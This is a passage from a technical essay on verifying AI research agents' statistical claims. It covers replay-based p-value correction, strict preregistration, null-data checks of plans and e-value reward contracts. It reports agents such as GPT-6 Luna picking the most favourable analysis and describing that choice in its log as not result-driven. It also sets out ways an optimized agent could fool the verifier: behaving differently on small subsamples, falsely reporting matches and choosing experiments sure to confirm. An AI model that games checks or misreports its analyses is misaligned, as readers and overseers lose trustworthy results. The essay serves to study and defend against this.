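5. From the matches, the verifier estimates the selection multiplier, λ. This is the rate at which the agent chooses q on favourable data, divided by its rate on all data. The corrected p-value is u × λ.

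### Why multiplying the p-value works

Suppose the null hypothesis of analysis q is true. If the agent always ran q, the p-value would be u or less with probability u. But readers see this analysis only when the agent chooses it. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(p ≤ u | q chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(q chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(q chosen) = u × λ(u).

So u × λ(u) is the probability of a p-value this small among the results that readers see. It is therefore a valid p-value for those results, and it falls to 0.05 or below in 5% of them.

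For example, suppose the agent chooses q with probability 1 − p, so it is more likely to choose q when the result looks good. Over all datasets, it chooses q half the time. Over datasets in which p is at most u, the average probability is 1 − u/2. The multiplier is therefore 2 − u. A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which is also the error rate for an agent that writes two independent null plans and hides one.

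With real data, the null hypothesis may be false, and favourable subsamples may then be much more common than the null hypothesis implies. The verifier therefore estimates two rates separately: a, the share of favourable replays that choose q, and b, the share of unfavourable ones. If the null hypothesis were true, favourable datasets would make up a share u of the total, so

λ = a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b).

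Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to the minimum-wage data, which cover 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that New Jersey's higher minimum wage had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. The replays chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). This gives

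λ = 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.0719) = 1.72,

and a corrected p-value of 0.0433. The researchers also calculate an upper limit that allows for the limited number of replays. It was 0.052 here, so the finding narrowly failed their test.

### How well the correction worked

With no real effect in the data, the share of findings that passed at the 5% level fell sharply:

| Data given to GPT-6 Luna | By the agent's own p-value | After the correction |
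|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment trial (99 datasets) | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three published studies with a placebo treatment (102 datasets) | 97.1% | 5.9% |

The 5.1% represents five datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers had no estimate and counted the finding as unconfirmed. The rate is low partly because of this rule.

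The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the replay method confirmed a finding 50% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. So an agent that can name the right outcome in advance does better by committing to it.

Replay can also expose selection that the agent denies. In a second application, Luna received a request, written in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, for a compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate. In its log, it described this as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, and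 the finding still passed.

On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier close to 1. On the full dataset, it declined to lead with the most compelling result, although it said it had looked at about thirty results. Yet the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials that contained no effect. If an agent shows no sign of selecting its results on one task, a developer can't infer that it won't do so on others.

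### Why the agents' own corrections fell short

Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm method, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053.

A Bonferroni or Holm correction is valid if it covers every analysis that the agent might have reported on any dataset. Sol counted only the 26 it ran on this dataset. That number depends on the data, and it ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples. Between 25% and 36% of Sol's replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the correction covered too few analyses to be valid. Correcting for all 129 analyses that the replays chose would have raised any p-value above 0.008 to 1.

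The agents also rarely reported their corrections prominently. In the simulated trials without an effect, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, and Luna corrected 58%. But no agent returned the corrected value as the p-value of its finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings mentioned it in their opening. Liu's one-sentence rule, which nearly eliminated false claims about investment returns, may have worked better because it required the agents to base their verdict on the correction.

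Self-correction can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 datasets with a moderate true effect on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Its reports kept 30 of the 49 effects, while a correction for how Sol selected this analysis would have kept 39.

### Whether an optimized agent would defeat the correction

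The replay method assumes that the prompt is fixed and doesn't depend on the data, that the agent selects much the same way on subsamples as on the full dataset, and that it accurately reports what it did. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for the replays to find it. Nobody has tested the method on an agent trained to get past it, so the rest of this subsection is inference.

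If an agent is rewarded for low corrected p-values, its one good way to reduce its multiplier is to choose its analysis without regard to the result, which brings the multiplier to 1. An agent does this when it commits to its plan before reading the data.

The agent could also behave differently on small datasets. Suppose it has twenty independent analyses available and there is no real effect to find. On a large dataset, it reports the analysis with the lowest p-value. On a small one, it picks an analysis at random. Because the replays use small subsamples, the agent chooses the original analysis equally often in them whether the result is favourable or not. The multiplier is therefore 1, so the verifier makes no correction, and the agent still gets a false confirmation 64% of the time. In early trials, agents noticed that the subsamples didn't match the number of participants stated in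 the documentation, and the researchers had to change the documentation. If the data come from a randomized experiment, the verifier could shuffle the treatment labels and replay the agent on datasets of the original size, which would make this strategy much harder.

Inaccurate reporting would also lower the multiplier. In the minimum-wage example, 100 false claims of a match among the 1,850 unfavourable replays would have brought it down to 1. The researchers had a stronger model, Sol, check Luna's claims in that example. However, Sol compared the agents' descriptions of their analyses, so a verifier who doubts the agent would also have to check the code.

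The assumption of a fixed prompt fails if an operator runs the agent twenty times with different prompts and publishes the best result. Replaying the published run doesn't reveal the other nineteen. The verifier has to replay the whole selection process, including any program that wrote the prompts, and can't do this if a person chose among the runs.

Replay also cannot detect that an agent generated twenty datasets and kept one, because all its subsamples come from the kept dataset. It needs a large sample, too. In the fine-tuning example, a tenth of the data would be one training run per method, which is too few to calculate the t-test.

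### Trust, records and costs compared

| | STAR | Reusable holdout | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | A data owner who doesn't collude with the agent, and at least one server | The party that holds the data | The agent's reports, or whoever checks them, and the verifier |
| What is recorded | Every test and its result, in public | The budget used, and whatever else the holder chooses to log | The original code and the choice made in each replay |
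| What it costs | Seconds to minutes per test, on tests adapted to encrypted data | Noisy answers, and new data once the budget runs out | 240 to 3,000 agent runs per finding in the published trials |
| Can the agent have seen the data? | No | No | Yes |

STAR suits a valuable dataset shared by people who don't trust one another. A developer who already controls the agent's environment can get much the same protection without the encryption by holding the data, running the committed code itself and logging each test. The developer would still need an error budget, because the agent learns something from every result it receives.

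Replay is the only one of the three that works after the agent has seen the data, but it is expensive. If one analysis costs a dollar in computing, correcting it costs several hundred dollars or more. A developer could save money by replaying only a random selection of findings, chosen after the agent reports them.

All three methods check whether the agent's choice of test depended on the data, but not whether the data could have contradicted the hypothesis.

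## Hypotheses vague enough to fit any outcome

An agent that commits to the hypothesis "method A will affect performance" can game preregistration without hiding plans or looking at the data early. It can claim confirmation if A scores higher or lower than the comparison method, or if the two differ on some measure it picks later.

### Measuring vagueness

One measure of vagueness is the share of possible outcomes that the agent could report as a confirmation. In the earlier example with ten test sets, there were 1,024 possible lists of winners. The prediction that A will win on at least one test set fits 1,023 of them, while the prediction that A will win on at least eight fits 56, or 5.5%.

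Some outcomes are usually more likely than others, so it is better to weight each one by its probability under the null hypothesis. Let v be the probability that the agent could report a confirmation if the null hypothesis were true. For a single test at the usual threshold, v is 5%. If a plan allows several readings, v is the probability that at least one of them gives a confirmation, because the agent can choose its reading after seeing the results.

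If a plan leaves the direction open, v is 10%, as it was for a pair of opposite predictions. If readers accept any difference at all, v is close to 100%.

A plan may also name a concept without saying how to measure it. "Performance" could mean accuracy, speed, answer length or something else. With five independent measures, v is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) discusses a published paper that was presented as preregistered. Critics found that the paper's plan never explained how the researchers would measure replicability, on which their main claim depended, although it described other calculations at length.

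The agent has a similar choice if the preregistration doesn't include rules for excluding runs. It could call A's worst run and B's best run outliers and drop both. With ten runs per method and normally distributed scores, this alone raises v to about 20%.

A decision rule can be perfectly precise and still be too generous. Suppose a hypothesis counts as supported if any of three outcomes in either of two subgroups is significant. That makes six tests. If all six null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent,

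v = 1 − 0.95^6 = 0.26.

With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests, v is still 19%. Dividing the threshold by six would bring it back to 5% or less. (Claude Code, when told to favour the hypothesis, usually stated no rule at all.)

Attaching a precise test to a broader claim is harder to detect, because v stays at 5%. The agent might test whether A beats B on GSM8K and then report that A improves reasoning. If A only teaches the model to write its answers in the format the scoring program expects, and the experiment has 80% power to detect the resulting difference, the test will pass 80% of the time even though the claim about reasoning is false. To catch this, a reader has to take "A does not improve reasoning" as the null hypothesis and ask how often the test would pass under it.

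### Making a vague hypothesis strict

Suppose the agent proposes that "method A improves reasoning, especially on harder problems". This gives a direction, but it doesn't define "reasoning" or "harder", and "especially" lets the agent claim success from an overall gain or from the hard problems alone. A strict version might read:

```
Hypothesis:  A gives higher accuracy than B on the GSM8K test questions
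             whose published solution has six or more steps.
Outcome:     share of final answers that equal the published answer;
             one attempt per question; a missing answer counts as wrong.
Experiment:  10 training runs per method, same base model,
             seeds from the first beacon value of the next day.
Exclusions:  none; a crashed run restarts with the same seed.
Analysis:    one-sided Welch t-test on the 20 accuracy scores.
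Rule:        refuted if the data reject a lead of 1 point or more (at 0.05);
             otherwise confirmed if p < 0.05;
             otherwise inconclusive.
Scope:       only this test counts, and the claim covers only
             these questions and this base model.
```

The strict version is less exciting because it doesn't cover reasoning in general. To make the broader claim, an agent would have to list several kinds of reasoning task and state how many A must win.

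### What audits of human plans found

Researchers who preregister often leave their plans this open, whether or not they mean to take advantage of it. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 choices that can make a statistically significant result more likely. For example, an experiment with three conditions allows seven comparisons, because the researcher can compare all three, leave out any one, or merge any two.

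They want a plan to be specific, precise and exhaustive. A specific plan describes every step, and a precise one allows only one interpretation of each. An exhaustive plan also rules out any other steps, which they say requires the word "only". They recommend writing the analysis code in advance and running it once.

In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) scored plans on 29 of the 34 choices. A plan gets 0 for a choice it leaves open, 1 for a partial restriction, 2 for a complete one and 3 if it also rules out any alternative. The median score was 0.57 out of 3 for the 53 plans written in a loose format and 0.81 for the 52 written in a structured format with 26 questions. A randomly chosen structured plan would outscore a randomly chosen loose one about three times in four, but even the best plan scored only 1.47.

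| Choice | Left open in loose format | Left open in structured format |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the hypothesis | 21% | 35% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% |
| Criteria for drawing a conclusion | 85% | 2% |

The structured form helped most where it included a direct question. None of the 105 plans explicitly ruled out reporting other outcomes, perhaps because the researchers thought this was obvious. Two coders read each plan independently and agreed on the number of hypotheses in only 14% of cases.

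The comparison doesn't prove that the form caused the improvement, since researchers chose their own format. The structured plans also came from a contest with $1,000 prizes, in which the Center for Open Science checked each entry for completeness.

In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared 300 preregistrations with the papers that followed. Many plans lacked methodological details, and many papers contained undisclosed departures from their plans, mainly in data collection, statistical models and participant exclusions. Plans written on more comprehensive templates tended to contain more of the necessary information.

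Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique*, objects to the comparison of templates. He helped design AsPredicted, a platform with a short form, whose plans scored worse than those on the Open Science Framework. About 85% of the Open Science Framework sample came from a single prize contest that had already screened entries for completeness, whereas the AsPredicted plans had not been screened this way. Van den Akker, in *Response to Colada 120*, concedes that the data can't support strong causal claims about templates and says the paper makes none, but the paper's abstract recommends developing more comprehensive templates.

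Simonsohn also thinks the coders were too strict. They judged each plan on its own, although readers also have the paper and know the field's conventions, such as using a two-sided test at the 5% level. He examined the AsPredicted plan with the lowest score, equivalent to 8 out of 100. The researchers predicted that people who circled the word "we" in a text would recall locations better than people who circled "I", especially if they were White. Their plan named one outcome, two conditions, an analysis and a sample size of about 130.

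By our measure, that plan is fairly strict. The researchers could claim support from an overall effect or from a difference between the groups. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, each has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the predicted direction, so v is at most 5%, not counting what the researchers could gain from exclusions and small changes in sample size. A plan can therefore omit many details and still leave researchers few ways to claim support. Simonsohn prefers short plans because people read them, and notes that the preregistration for the study he criticises was 6,247 words long.

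Conventions protect readers less well from an optimizing agent, which will learn to use any choice the plan leaves open if doing so brings a reward. A long plan is also less of a burden when software reads it.

*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a later paper by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. It found no association between preregistration and the share of significant results, though the margin of error was wide. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 people compared with 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a drop in false positives.

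Autism research shows similar gaps on a smaller scale. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, Linden and colleagues, 2024) found preregistrations for 192 of 8,597 papers in six journals. The researchers sampled 31 and set aside 14 because the plan lacked basic details. Ten of those 14 were trials of treatments, whose registries don't ask for an analysis plan. Of the 14 other plans the researchers assessed in full, only four led to papers that followed the plan or disclosed every change.

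### Plans written as code

An executable analysis plan removes most ambiguity of wording, because the program won't run unless it specifies its input file, outcome variable and test. A machine-readable hypothesis likewise removes most ambiguity about the verdict. It lists each criterion as a quantity, a comparison and a number, such as "mean of A minus mean of B is greater than 0, with p below 0.05". A logical formula combines the criteria into "confirmed", "refuted" or "inconclusive". Software can check that the analysis outputs every quantity in the formula and that no possible result leads to two verdicts.

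However, code can be unambiguous and still be generous:

```
p = welch(A, B)
if p >= 0.05:
    p = welch(drop_lowest(A), drop_highest(B))
return "confirmed" if p < 0.05 else "inconclusive"
```

This program has only one interpretation, and the agent can commit to it before any data exist. But it never returns "refuted", and it confirms a false hypothesis about 20% of the time because it removes inconvenient runs whenever the first test fails.

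Banning all branches that depend on the data would be too strict. There may be good reason to switch to a different test if the scores are badly skewed, and such a branch is harmless as long as v stays near 5%. A long program can contain dozens of branches, so reading it may not be enough to find the harmful ones.

### Running the plan on null data

A verifier can estimate v by running the committed program on data that contain no effect. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* recommends including a mock dataset and analysis code in a preregistration, which would give the verifier almost everything needed for this check.

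1. The verifier creates 1,000 datasets in the format that the program expects, with no difference between A and B. It can simulate the scores, or take scores from a pilot and shuffle the labels "A" and "B" at random.
2. It runs the program on every dataset and counts the verdicts of "confirmed".
3. It rejects the plan if the count is too high.

A developer can do this before its agent starts the experiment. A journal that sees only a hash at first can do it when the agent opens the commitment.

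If v is 5%, the program will confirm 50 of the 1,000 datasets on average. The standard error is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7 confirmations, so the estimate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the verifier rejects any plan with more than 70 confirmations, it will wrongly reject a sound plan about once in 400 times and accept a plan with a v of 10% less than once in 1,000 times. The rule with six independent tests would produce about 265 confirmations, and the program above would produce about 200, so both would fail. A plan with a v of 7% would pass about half the time. Using 10,000 datasets would expose such a plan, because the standard error would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points.

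The estimate is accurate only if the null data are realistic. Suppose the program treats every answer from the twenty models as independent, and the verifier simulates independent answers too. The check will then estimate v at 5%. But some training runs turn out better than others, so answers from the same model tend to be right or wrong together. If this makes scores vary twice as much between runs as they would with independent answers, the true v is 21%.

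Shuffling the real scores after the experiment would reveal the problem, if the verifier keeps all the answers from one run together. Twenty runs can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, which is plenty for the check. Shuffling also makes it harder for an agent to write a program that recognises simulated data and applies a stricter rule to them.

A program that always returned "inconclusive" would pass the check too. The verifier should therefore also simulate data in which A is clearly better and data in which B is, and see whether the program returns "confirmed" for the first and "refuted" for the second. These checks don't help when the agent attaches a precise test to a broader claim, because the simulated data contain only the scores the agent chose to measure. Someone still has to compare the test with the sentence the agent wants to publish.

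### Scoring a forecast instead of a verdict

A developer can also stop rewarding confirmations, ask the agent for a probability for every possible result, and score the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best average score to an agent that reports the probabilities it believes.

The quadratic rule shows why this works. Suppose the agent believes that A will win with probability q but reports p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if A wins and p² if it loses, so the expected penalty is

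q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q.

For a forecast with many possible results, a logarithmic rule is simpler. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the result that occurred, so 0 is perfect and lower scores are worse. Suppose the agent forecasts A's lead over B in accuracy, using ten ranges that are each one percentage point wide, except for the open-ended range at each end. A vague forecast gives each range 10%, while a sharp one gives 63% to a lead of 1 to 2 points, 15% to each neighbouring range and 1% to each of the other seven.

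| Where A's lead falls | Score of the vague forecast | Score of the sharp forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 points | −3.3 | −0.7 |
| In either neighbouring range | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| In any other range | −3.3 | −6.6 |

No result can contradict the vague forecast, but it always scores −3.3. The sharp forecast averages −1.7 if its probabilities are right, but −5.3 if the agent is bluffing and all ten ranges are equally likely. In that case, the agent would have scored better with the vague forecast.

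The developer has to reward the score itself. If it instead gave one point for every score above −1, an agent with no idea which range was right would do best by putting nearly all its probability on one of them. That bluff would earn the point a tenth of the time, while an honest vague forecast would never earn it.

Forecasts still need the earlier safeguards. An agent that has already seen the result can assign it a probability of 100% and get a perfect score, and an agent that commits to ten forecasts can reveal only the best one. The plan must also define the outcome as strictly as before, or the agent can choose the measure that fits its forecast. A good forecast doesn't establish that A is better than B, so readers who want that answer still need a test.

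### Comparing the finished report with the plan

Even a strict plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report the outcomes they specified in advance and declare any changes.

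Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the paper disclosed it, so the discrepancies include only undisclosed changes. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

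Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The draft standard *ERC-8412* cites COMPare as a reason to automate the comparison. It is meant for AI agents that buy work from one another, and would operate as follows:

1. The buyer registers a hash of its acceptance criteria before any work exists, along with a list that marks which items are required and which it may waive.
2. When the work arrives, a verifier records each item as met, waived, unmet or not applicable, and gives an overall verdict.
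3. A program on the blockchain rejects the verdict "satisfied" if any required item is unmet.

For our plan, we might require the report to give accuracy on the named questions, the seeds to match the beacon value, and the verdict to match the committed program's output. An agent that switched to a different outcome would fail the first requirement and couldn't receive a verdict of "satisfied".

The blockchain program doesn't read the report, though. It relies on the verifier to judge each item, and a careless or dishonest verifier can record a switched outcome as met. An itemized record lets a challenger dispute a specific entry, but if the criterion is vague, the challenger has nothing definite to dispute.

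Strict rules can also produce unintended results. A reviewer of the draft considered a rule that requires all the mandatory items and at least two optional ones. If the work meets every mandatory item and one optional item, and the other optional item doesn't apply, the rule gives "not satisfied". But the draft allowed that verdict only if at least one item was unmet, so the verifier had no valid verdict to record. Testing the criteria on invented cases would catch some of these mistakes, much as running analysis code on null data catches mistakes in the code.

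Language models could do some of the verifier's reading, but they are not yet accurate enough to work alone. The model Luo and colleagues used to look for flaws in papers was right only 74% of the time, even when it had the logs and code.

Comparing a plan with a report may be easier if the plan is a list of precise criteria. When the plan is vague, it is uncertain whether the report matches it. Bakker and colleagues' trained coders gave the same score only 75% of the time before they discussed their differences. COMPare's checks were much more reliable. Two researchers and a senior academic went through each trial, and public scrutiny of their data revealed only two errors among 756 discrepancies. A model could save much of the time such checks take by finding the relevant passages in the plan and the report, and leaving a person to decide whether they match.

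### Recording deviations from the plan

A system that rejected every departure from a plan would sometimes force an agent to report a worse analysis. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, argues that registration should make departures visible rather than forbid them. An outcome may prove unsuitable for analysis, or researchers may find a better method. Poole and colleagues cite further reasons for departures from Lakens, including mistakes in the plan, unforeseen events and statistical assumptions that turn out to be false.

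Bakker and colleagues had to deviate from their own plan. They had drawn 250 preregistrations at random, expecting to find enough in the loose format, but only 31 were eligible, so they drew another 250 with the same code and reported the change. This change seems unlikely to have favoured their hypothesis.

An optimizing agent needs tighter rules, because it will learn to find reasons to change the planned analysis whenever the result is unwelcome. If it can choose between the original analysis and one alternative, each with a 5% error rate, the overall error rate, v, can rise to almost 10%. How strictly the system treats a change should depend on what the agent could have known at the time.

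The official data don't exist until the beacon issues the value that determines the seeds. Before then, the agent can publish a new commitment that contains the hash of the old one, and open both later. This does little harm as long as only the latest version counts and it also passes the check on null data.

To change a hypothesis's wording once the data exist, the agent should publish an amendment that gives the old wording, the new wording, the reason and everything it had seen by then. Willroth and Atherton's template for human researchers, which Poole and colleagues recommend, also shows the two wordings side by side and adds the likely consequences of the change. The agent would run both versions of the program and report both verdicts, but only the original could earn a reward for confirmation. If the original could no longer run, the verdict would be "inconclusive".

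The agent can avoid some amendments by stating in its plan how it will handle foreseeable problems. For example, the plan might specify a rank-based test if the scores are heavily skewed, or a result of "inconclusive" if more than two runs can't be completed. The verifier can then test these branches on null data along with the rest of the program.

If the agent believes its amended analysis is better, it can commit to that analysis as a new plan and run it on new seeds. In the fine-tuning example, this would take another twenty training runs, and a false hypothesis would again have only a 5% chance of passing.

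## Choosing which experiments to commit to

Suppose an agent writes one strict plan per experiment, commits to it before any data exist, runs it once and reports the verdict. It can still mislead readers by choosing experiments whose outcome suits it. In the fine-tuning example, it could do so in several ways:

- Test something nearly certain. The claim that A beats the same model without any fine-tuning will almost always pass.
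- Choose a weak baseline. The agent tries fifty settings of method A, picks the best, and runs method B with its default settings.
- Choose a favourable setting, such as small models and GSM8K, because A does best there.
- Avoid a test that may go badly. If A seems to lose its lead as models grow, the agent stops before the large ones.
- Leave awkward work unregistered. The agent calls the comparisons that A loses "exploration" and commits only to those it expects A to win.

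Fresh seeds and outside replications don't expose any of this, because each result is true of the experiment that produced it. Suppose A and B are equally good on average across twenty test sets, but A's true lead varies between sets with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An experiment that measures the lead with a standard error of one point will find A significantly better on a randomly chosen set about 23% of the time. On the set where A leads by most, both the experiment and a rerun will find A significantly better more than 90% of the time, and the result will mislead only readers who take that set as typical.

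### Preregistering the design that gives the wanted answer

Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, calls this practice pre-hacking, short for preregistered p-hacking. His argument is about human researchers. They gain by reporting results that differ from the published literature, and their results depend on small choices of design and analysis. A plan that meets every requirement of Wicherts and colleagues fixes those choices, but the researcher still decides what they are. Many teams can therefore meet those requirements and still produce contradictory findings across a field.

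Maziarz gives examples from medicine. The cancer drug trastuzumab had large effects in trials that selected patients by a biological marker, but a later trial that left out the patients most likely to benefit found no significant advantage. A company testing an older antihistamine that causes dry mouth can compare it with a sugar pill or with a placebo that also causes dry mouth. Patients who notice a side effect may assume they are taking the real drug and report feeling better, so comparing the drug with a sugar pill makes it look more effective.

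The trastuzumab trials show how much the choice of patients matters, but that choice was also medically sound. The results would mislead only if the company claimed that the drug helped everyone.

Maziarz cites the Proteus phenomenon, in which early replications of clinical trials contradict the original result more often than chance would predict, as evidence that researchers seek contrary results. This is weak evidence about motives. Journals favour striking findings, so the first published result is often exaggerated, and later ones would tend to fall short of it even if nobody wanted to contradict it. An agent's incentive is easier to establish because its developer writes the reward. If the agent earns a point for each confirmed prediction, it doesn't need novel results and will favour designs likely to confirm its predictions.

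The evidence that results are fragile is stronger. Maziarz cites a study by Carp that identified nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-imaging experiment and found that the results varied substantially. He also cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who pooled 19 social science studies and found that differences in design changed the results about as much as differences in analysis, and much more than differences between the populations studied. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment suggest that the results of experiments on language models are fragile too. Large effects survive more of these choices of design and analysis, and one of Maziarz's remedies is to test only treatments with large effects.

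Deliberate pre-hacking also requires researchers to know which design will give the answer they want. Maziarz suspects that experienced researchers have an intuition for this, but he doesn't measure how well they can predict it. If they can't, a fragile result is just as likely to go against them. An agent whose experiments take few resources doesn't need this intuition because it can pilot every design, and the pilots don't count as cheating if it tests the chosen design on new data.

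### Confirmation rates and information

A developer that rewards confirmations encourages the agent to test what everyone already believes. To see how little such tests teach, we can measure information in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. Suppose readers give a claim a 90% chance of being true, and the agent runs a decisive test, one that never gives the wrong answer. If the test confirms the claim, readers gain log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. If it refutes the claim, they gain log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. The average is

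0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

A claim that readers hold at 50% yields one bit whichever way the test turns out.

| Readers' probability for each claim | Confirmations in 100 decisive tests | Information from the 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 bits |
| 90% | 90 | 47 bits |
| 99% | 99 | 8 bits |

Real tests sometimes give wrong results, so they provide less information, but the agent still has an incentive to choose claims that are likely to be confirmed. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, a claim believed 90% likely to be true passes 72.5% of the time, and testing it yields 0.17 bits of information on average. A claim believed 10% likely passes only 12.5% of the time, but testing it yields 0.21 bits on average. An agent that earns a point per confirmation would earn nearly six times as much from the likely claim, although readers would learn less from the test.

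These are the readers' probabilities, so a test is still informative if the agent already knows the answer but readers don't. Bits don't measure importance, since an agent could find any number of questions with two equally likely answers that nobody cares about.

The agent can also protect its confirmation rate by avoiding risky tests. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied a similar habit in people by asking them to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. They proposed triples and were told whether each one followed the rule. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers that rise by two" may try 4-6-8 and 10-12-14, hear "yes" each time, and never learn that the rule allows any three rising numbers. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) runs this task with language models and measures the ratio of proposed triples that contradict the model's current guess to those that fit it.

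A low ratio doesn't always indicate bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can refute it. *Failing to Falsify* mostly uses broad rules, which make this problem less serious. An ordinary mathematics test can likewise refute an agent's claim that A is better at mathematics, as long as A has a real chance of losing.

### When a worthless experiment pays

An agent may even commit to a claim it knows to be false, because a false claim passes a test at the 5% level one time in twenty. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the experiment and the size of the reward. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that doesn't.

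Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time while effective ones pass 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a trial of an ineffective drug earns $5 million on average, for a net loss of $5 million, so the company won't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial earns $50 million on average, for a profit of $40 million, so companies will test drugs they know to be ineffective. If they test twenty of these for every effective drug, about 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

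An agent's experiments cost less, and often cost less relative to the reward. In our deposit example, an experiment costs $75 and a confirmed result earns $10,000. At a significance threshold of 0.05, testing a false hypothesis earns $500 on average, for a profit of $425. A hundred such experiments cost $7,500 and return about $50,000. To make them unprofitable on average, the threshold must be no higher than the cost divided by the reward, which is 0.0075 here. If the experiment is a few model calls that cost a dollar in total, the threshold must be at most 0.0001.

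This calculation uses the cost of the cheapest experiment the rules allow. A false hypothesis passes 5% of the time however much data the agent collects, so an agent without a true hypothesis to test will collect as little as possible. The developer therefore has to set a minimum sample size as well as a threshold.

Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. They assume the final trials cost $50 million and calculate a company's expected gain from submitting a placebo.

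| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| At least one significant trial out of two | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

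The FDA does not typically follow the loosest rule, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay for a doubtful drug. An agent that starts each run with a clean record faces few of these risks.

### Paying in proportion to the evidence

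To solve this, Bates and colleagues propose a statistical contract, an agreement made before the experiment that fixes how the reward will depend on the data. The contract uses e-values. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2025) define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. Unlike a p-value, an e-value is larger when the evidence against the null hypothesis is stronger.

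1. The regulator announces the contract.
2. The agent chooses an e-value, meaning a formula that will turn the data into a number e. The regulator checks that the formula averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.
3. The agent pays the entry cost C and runs the experiment.
4. The agent receives C × e.

If the null hypothesis holds, the agent can't profit on average:

expected profit = expected value of (C × e − C) = C × (expected value of e − 1)

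≤ C × (1 − 1) = 0.

Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that any contract under which no false hypothesis is profitable must have this form. A regulator that doesn't know how many hypotheses are false therefore has no other safe choice.

A simple e-value illustrates the contract. Suppose the agent trains A and B in ten pairs and records which scores higher in each. If the methods are equally good, A wins each pair with probability one half. The agent starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever A wins and by 0.5 whenever A loses. The final number is the e-value. Because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, the e-value averages 1 if the methods are equally good.

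| Pairs that A wins, out of ten | e-value | Reward for an entry cost of $75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | $18 |
| 7 | 2.1 | $160 |
| 8 | 6.4 | $481 |
| 9 | 19.2 | $1,442 |
| 10 | 57.7 | $4,325 |

If the methods are equally good, the agent makes a profit only 17% of the time, and its average reward equals the $75 it paid. If A's true win rate is 80% of pairs, the average reward is $1,034.

An ordinary significance test fits the same scheme. A rule that pays twenty times the entry cost C if p is at most 0.05, and nothing otherwise, also pays C on average under the null hypothesis. Bates and colleagues show that when the reward is capped at R, an agent that knows its true effect does best with an all-or-nothing test like this one, with a threshold of C/R. The regulator doesn't need to know R, because the agent has an incentive to choose that threshold.

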